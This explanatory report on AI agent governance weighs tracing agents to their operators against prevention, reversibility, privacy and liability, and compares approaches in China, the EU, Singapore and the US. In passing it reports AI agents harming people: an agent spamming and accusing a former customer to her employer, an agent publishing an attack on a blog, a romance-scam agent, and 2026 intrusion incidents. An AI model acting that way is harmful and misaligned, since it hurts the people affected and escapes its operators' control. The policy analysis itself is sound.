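Other critics doubt that states could tell when sabotage was justified. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a state might miss a rival's real progress or mistake normal activity for a threat. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that outsiders could not reliably monitor the point at which AI research becomes dangerous, and that sabotage would probably only delay a project. In two sets of tabletop exercises it describes, the US and China often sabotaged each other covertly, and both carried on more slowly. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor information would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, and that MAIM would at least give states a reason to accept inspections.

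*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a RAND proposal from April 2026, would deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient, so that an attack would achieve less. This approach relies less on knowing who the attacker is, because a data centre that can recover quickly is a less attractive target for every saboteur, including one the victim would not have suspected.

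## How much should AI governance rely on traceability?

Governments can put their effort into finding the culprit after an AI agent causes harm, or into making such harm rarer and less severe. For example, a data centre that recovers quickly limits the damage from an attack, whoever launched it. Most governments combine tracing with prevention and resilience, and the dispute is about how much to expect from tracing.

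### The case for relying on it

He and colleagues, who helped to build China's identity system for agents, call their argument the ex-post attribution thesis ("ex post" means after the event). It covers agent actions with legal consequences, such as fraud, negligent injury and breach of contract. They compare four ways of holding someone accountable for such actions:

| Approach | What it does | Does it give the victim a legal remedy? |
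|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Lets operators or the public watch what agents do | No. People can watch an anonymous agent closely and still have nobody to sue |
| Reputation | Gives each agent a lasting public record | No. The culprit's bad name does not compensate the victim |
| Prevention | Blocks harmful actions beforehand | No. Some harmful actions always get through |
| Attribution | Leads from the act to a definite person or organisation, through a legal process | Yes |

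The thesis is that the first three are useful but cannot replace attribution. The former customer in the broadband case has a complete record of the forty texts, but without attribution she has no one to sue.

Tracing is especially valuable when one operator harms many people, because a single successful trace could help all of them. Chocron and colleagues describe a romance-scam agent that talks to hundreds of victims, each of whom sees only the invented romantic partner.

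*Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that traceability also benefits honest operators. People are more willing to get into a stranger's car when a ride-sharing company has checked the driver's identity, and they may be more willing to deal with an agent if they know that someone is accountable for it. Linking agents to legal identities would also make it harder for one person to pose as many. The paper cites a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music with AI and streaming it through fake accounts.

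Tracing also protects agencies that did not cause the harm. A court that can identify the responsible agency has no reason to divide the damages by market share, and a regulator that can identify it has less reason to penalise all of that agency's competitors.

Lawsuits need an identified culprit, but victims can sometimes get compensation without one. In the United Kingdom, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which motor insurers fund, pays people injured by untraced hit-and-run drivers. A levy on model providers could do the same for victims of untraced agents. But careful operators would share the cost, and the fund wouldn't deter anyone.

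He and colleagues also concede that hiding operators' names weakens the other three approaches. A platform can ban an agent but not its owner, who can return with a new one. The old agent's bad reputation does not follow the owner, and nobody dealing with the new agent can see its owner's past offences.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Tracing harm to those responsible cannot undo a patient's death or restore the only copy of a deleted archive. *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2025) reports that experts at a closed workshop in 2025 warned of a growing "traceability crisis" and judged tools such as provenance data too brittle for agent actions that are fast and hard to reverse. This assessment rests on expert opinion rather than testing.

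The usual reply, made in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024), is that although a penalty comes after the harm, its crucial effect is to discourage people from taking the risk beforehand. But penalties deter only operators who can foresee the harm and have enough money to lose.

Tracing can also stop a harm from recurring. Suppose a faulty agent would destroy a different customer's family photographs each week for a year. An investigator who traces the second loss to the agent before the third can save the other 50 customers' photographs. If the agent destroys all 52 collections on the first day, tracing the loss saves no photographs.

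Prevention therefore has to come first when a single act could do severe, permanent damage. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, advises organisations to consider whether an agent's actions are reversible before deciding to use it. It recommends human approval for irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, making payments and sending communications. Under that rule, someone at the broadband agency would have had to approve the email to the employer.

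Approval is a weak safeguard if people don't read what they approve. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight becomes impractical at scale and that people come to trust a system that has usually been right. It also recommends limits that need no approval, such as giving an agent access only to the tools and data its task requires. A list of permitted recipients would have stopped the email even if nobody was paying attention.

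Another option is to make more actions reversible. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes rollbacks, which are ways to void or undo what an agent has done. For example, a bank could hold an agent's payments for a day so that they can be cancelled. Some actions can't be reversed this way, such as sending an accusation to someone's employer, once the employer has read it.

### Privacy and anonymous speech

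Suppose a nurse uses an agent to send journalists evidence that her hospital is unsafe. If the agent is linked to her legal identity, the hospital may find out who she is. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* argues for such links, but also warns that less anonymity could endanger people, hinder whistleblowing and discourage new ideas. It concludes that linking agents to legal identities may not be appropriate for every use.

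One reply is that the name can stay sealed until a court orders its release. In the Chinese system, for example, websites never receive the name, so they cannot sell or leak it, and a thief who breaks into one of the two agencies gets only half of what is needed to link an agent to a person. South Korea's real-name rule lacked this protection because websites held the identity data.

The seal protects people much less well from the state, which can compel both agencies to open it. He and colleagues are frank about other weaknesses too:

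- The system does not notify the person whom the authorities trace.
- Each agency can log its own step, but nobody can currently audit a whole trace, because combining the two logs would reveal the link that the design keeps apart.
- The State Information Center can see which agents belong to the same unnamed person, and so build up a profile of that person.
- Officials may start with serious crime and later trace people over minor offences or civil disputes.

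He and colleagues conclude that such a system is defensible only where judges credibly constrain the authorities, and they decline to say whether China meets that condition. There is good reason to think it does not, since in 2017 the president of China's supreme court, Zhou Qiang, publicly rejected judicial independence as a mistaken Western idea.

Other designs make abuse harder. In a threshold scheme, a trace might need cryptographic keys from three of five separate bodies, so no single official could order one. He and colleagues accept that this resists abuse better than their own system, but managing the keys across a country is difficult, and a lawful trace could fail if too few keyholders were available. The EU's digital identity wallet instead lets users decide what to reveal. That protects them well from the state, but an investigator learns nothing from the wallet if a user refuses.

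The rules for opening the seal matter as much as the technology. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court set conditions for identifying people who post anonymously online. The claimant must try to notify them, identify the statements at issue and produce evidence for each part of the claim. The court then weighs the right to speak anonymously against the strength of the case. Under a similar rule for agents, the nurse could object before the hospital learned her name. This would answer much of the privacy objection in countries with independent courts, though it would slow urgent investigations.

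Governments can also limit which actions leave a trace. He and colleagues call the traceable actions the accountability surface. A system might record nothing, or it might record each session, each call to a service or each message. More detailed records are stronger evidence, but they reveal more about a person's life. A government could require identification for payments and bulk messages while letting agents read and publish anonymously. That would make many frauds traceable and leave most speech anonymous, but it would not have identified the operator of MJ Rathbun, an agent that published its attack on a blog.

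### Does fear of blame keep incidents secret?

If coming forward leads to a lawsuit, a company may prefer to say nothing. Aviation deals with this by separating safety investigations from liability. Under international rules in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame. In the United States, nobody can use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about a crash as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Victims can still sue, and courts admit the board investigators' factual reports.

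Aviation also protects people who report mistakes that did not cause an accident. A Danish law of 2001 let air traffic controllers and pilots report such mistakes in confidence without fear of punishment, except in cases such as sabotage. Naviair, the country's air traffic control company, received 980 reports in the first year, up from about 15 the year before. This increase is strong evidence that fear had kept people quiet, but it does not prove that flying became safer.

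The AI incidents of 2026 fit the same pattern. After OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face intrusion, fifteen states sent it demands and LASST sued it. Google did not publicly confirm its incidents until a newspaper asked, and OpenAI kept quiet about the German wiki. Fear of liability may have contributed, but so may embarrassment or a belief that the incidents were minor.

A simple calculation shows how a government could encourage disclosure. Let *D* be the penalty for a company that comes forward, *C* the penalty for one that conceals an incident, and *q* the chance that outsiders trace a concealed incident. A company that cares only about penalties will come forward if

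*D* < *q* × *C*

If *D* is 300 and *q* is 10 per cent, the penalty for concealment has to be above 3,000. If better tracing raises *q* to 50 per cent, the penalty only has to be above 600. Better tracing makes voluntary disclosure more attractive, provided the law treats companies that come forward more leniently than those that do not.

Aviation is an imperfect model in other ways. A plane crash is obvious, but the organisations that Anthropic first contacted did not know anyone had entered their systems. A confidential reporting scheme for AI would therefore have to require companies to tell the victims. Aviation investigators can also compel companies to produce evidence, while METR and Redwood Research depended on OpenAI's permission.

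The best part of aviation's approach to copy may be its protection for individuals. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that a suspicious test run did not need to stop. An engineer who disagreed might have reported it to an outside safety body if neither the engineer nor those colleagues would be punished for an honest mistake. The company could remain liable to anyone it harmed, and courts could still obtain its logs. A scheme that also shielded the logs would go much further than aviation does and leave victims worse off.

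### Models that anyone can download

Someone who runs an open-weight model at home leaves no log with a model provider. One response would be to stop developers from releasing the weights of the most capable models, so that people could use them only through a host that keeps records.

People who favour restrictions usually argue more about safety than about tracing. Bernardi and colleagues note that small teams with access to a model's weights can cheaply remove its safeguards, and that people have already used open models to make sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, argued that some future models might be too dangerous to release, and that developers could provide many of the benefits of openness in other ways.

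Opponents reply that openness stimulates innovation, spreads power beyond a few companies and lets outsiders examine the models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that an open model should be judged by how much danger it adds beyond what people can already do with closed models or a search engine. They found that most research on misuse had not measured this. Models have become far more capable since then, so that finding is out of date, but the added danger is still the right thing to measure.

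A ban would do fairly little to improve tracing. Nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded, and developers in other countries could keep releasing new models. Training is also getting cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing for GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, while two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. If a rule applied above a fixed level of capability, it would therefore cover more and more small developers, and perhaps eventually individuals. Limiting the rule to the most advanced models of the day would make it easier to enforce, but would exempt older models as newer ones overtook them.

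A ban would also push more agent activity through a few hosts, which would hold the records. A doctor or journalist who runs a model privately to protect patients or sources would have to trust one of those hosts.

A less burdensome approach is to ask for identification where an agent acts rather than where its model runs. An agent on a home computer still needs a bank to move money and a phone network to send texts, and both could refuse anonymous agents. This would miss agents that pose as people or break into systems. If a model could help someone kill thousands of people, there may be a good case for withholding its weights, but the reason would be to prevent the deaths, since identifying the killer afterwards would do little to make up for them.

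### When nobody broke a rule

Suppose ten marketing agencies each have an AI agent that sends the same customer three texts a week, the most the law allows. She receives thirty texts a week and stops reading her messages, including one from her doctor. Investigators could trace every text to its operator and still find no operator that broke the law. The remedy would be a shared limit on texts from all ten agencies, which someone would have to set and enforce.

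Financial markets have had a similar problem. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Official investigators attributed the crash to one large automated sell order and how other traders' programs reacted to it. Regulators then required trading in a share to pause when its price moves too fast. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing deceptive orders that contributed to the crash, and he later pleaded guilty. Researchers disagree about how much his orders contributed. Punishing him may have deterred other cheats, but it did not change how lawful programs reacted to one another.

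Looking for a culprit can also distract people from causes like these. *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado, 2025) argues that blaming individual users takes attention away from companies and governments. It cites a study in which AI assistants misrepresented news content 45 per cent of the time, while a small notice under ChatGPT tells users to check important information themselves. It also cites research on climate debates, where talk of personal responsibility competes with talk of systemic change for limited attention.

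This is an opinion article, and the climate research does not show that tracing AI harms has the same effect. Maitra and colleagues also accept that users bear some responsibility, and they want companies to face consequences, which usually can't be imposed without knowing which company did what. Their concern applies most to tracing that stops at the user. For example, an inquiry into a lawyer who cited an invented case should also examine why the software presented the case so confidently.

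Records can help reveal a pattern even when they do not identify a wrongdoer. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes separate channels for agents' internet traffic, partly so that researchers could study the economic effects of large numbers of agents. A phone network with a separate channel for agents could count the thirty texts. But the paper does not cover broader effects such as mass unemployment, and records cannot determine how much unemployment a society should accept in exchange for cheaper services.

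### What governments have chosen

| Place | Main approach | Who holds the records | Who can demand them |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Prevention first, with logs for high-risk systems from December 2027 | The companies that supply and use the system | Public authorities, and courts in some claims for damages |
| China | Identification beforehand, with extra controls in sensitive sectors | Registration services, government agencies and the services that agents use | Legal authorities |
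| Singapore | Prevention first, with agents identified inside each organisation | The organisation that deploys the agent | The framework creates no new right to demand them |
| US standards bodies | Voluntary standards for identifying agents | Mainly the organisation that runs the agent | The standards create no new right to demand them |

China has gone furthest towards identifying agents in advance. Guidelines from May 2026 call for exploring registration platforms and digital identities for agents, according to a translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. National standards followed in July. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) explains that a registration service verifies each agent, gives it a unique code and can later suspend or revoke its registration. Officials issued more than 2,000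 codes at the launch event, according to Lin and Zhang's *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection* (2026).

This still falls well short of identifying everyone. The July standards are guidance, and no law required registration in the separate system that He and colleagues describe. Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook* reports that China's plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for standards on agent identifiers but does not yet settle how to authenticate agents or prove their authority to act for someone.

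The Chinese guidelines also include a good deal of prevention. They reserve some decisions for users and, in sensitive sectors, provide for official filing, testing and product recalls. They leave everyday office and entertainment agents mostly to self-assessment and platform rules. Tracing a culprit does little about loss of control, which an official lists as a risk alongside privacy leaks and unauthorised actions in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026).

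Registration, unlike logs, also lets the authorities cut off an agent without waiting for a trial. In the system that He and colleagues describe, officials could block all of one person's agents without learning who that person is. They could use this power to stop a dangerous agent quickly or to silence a critic. Only authorised government agencies may request a block, but He and colleagues say it is not settled which agencies qualify or how someone could appeal.

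In Singapore, IMDA advises organisations that use AI agents to limit what each agent can do, give it an identity tied to a supervising agent, a user or a department, and record who delegated what authority. An agent should never have wider permissions than the person who authorised it. Version 1.5 of Singapore's framework, published in May 2026, adds guidance on managing agent identities, according to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026). This approach should work well for a bank checking on its own staff, but it does less for the former customer, who would have to persuade the agency to show her its records or find a court that would order it to.

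The EU comes closest to tracing on demand. Authorities will be able to ask for the logs of a high-risk system, and under the new Product Liability Directive a court can order a defendant to disclose evidence. But the EU does not require each agent to have an ID, and whoever wants the records must already know which company to ask. In the United States, NIST's principles would help with this by giving each agent an identity that leads back to whoever launched it, but following them is voluntary.

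Liability rules may determine how many online platforms require AI agents to be traceable. Participants in the Institute for Security and Technology's workshop expected platforms to insist on strict identification and detailed records if the platforms had to pay for the harm agents cause. If customers had to pay, participants expected customers to be slow to adopt agents. The group favoured deciding in advance who is responsible for each stage of an agent's life, for example through strict liability. That would leave less to trace. If the law always held the operator liable to the victim, the victim would need to find the operator but would not have to prove which component had failed.

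None of these approaches deals well with an agent from another country. He and colleagues argue that a country with strong courts should refuse tracing requests from a country without them, unless the request meets its own standards of due process. They predict that this will split the market for agents between the two kinds of country. The refusal would protect dissidents, but also fraudsters who registered their agents in the country that refuses. If the broadband agency had operated from abroad, the former customer might have had a valid agent ID but no authority willing to tell her whose it was.
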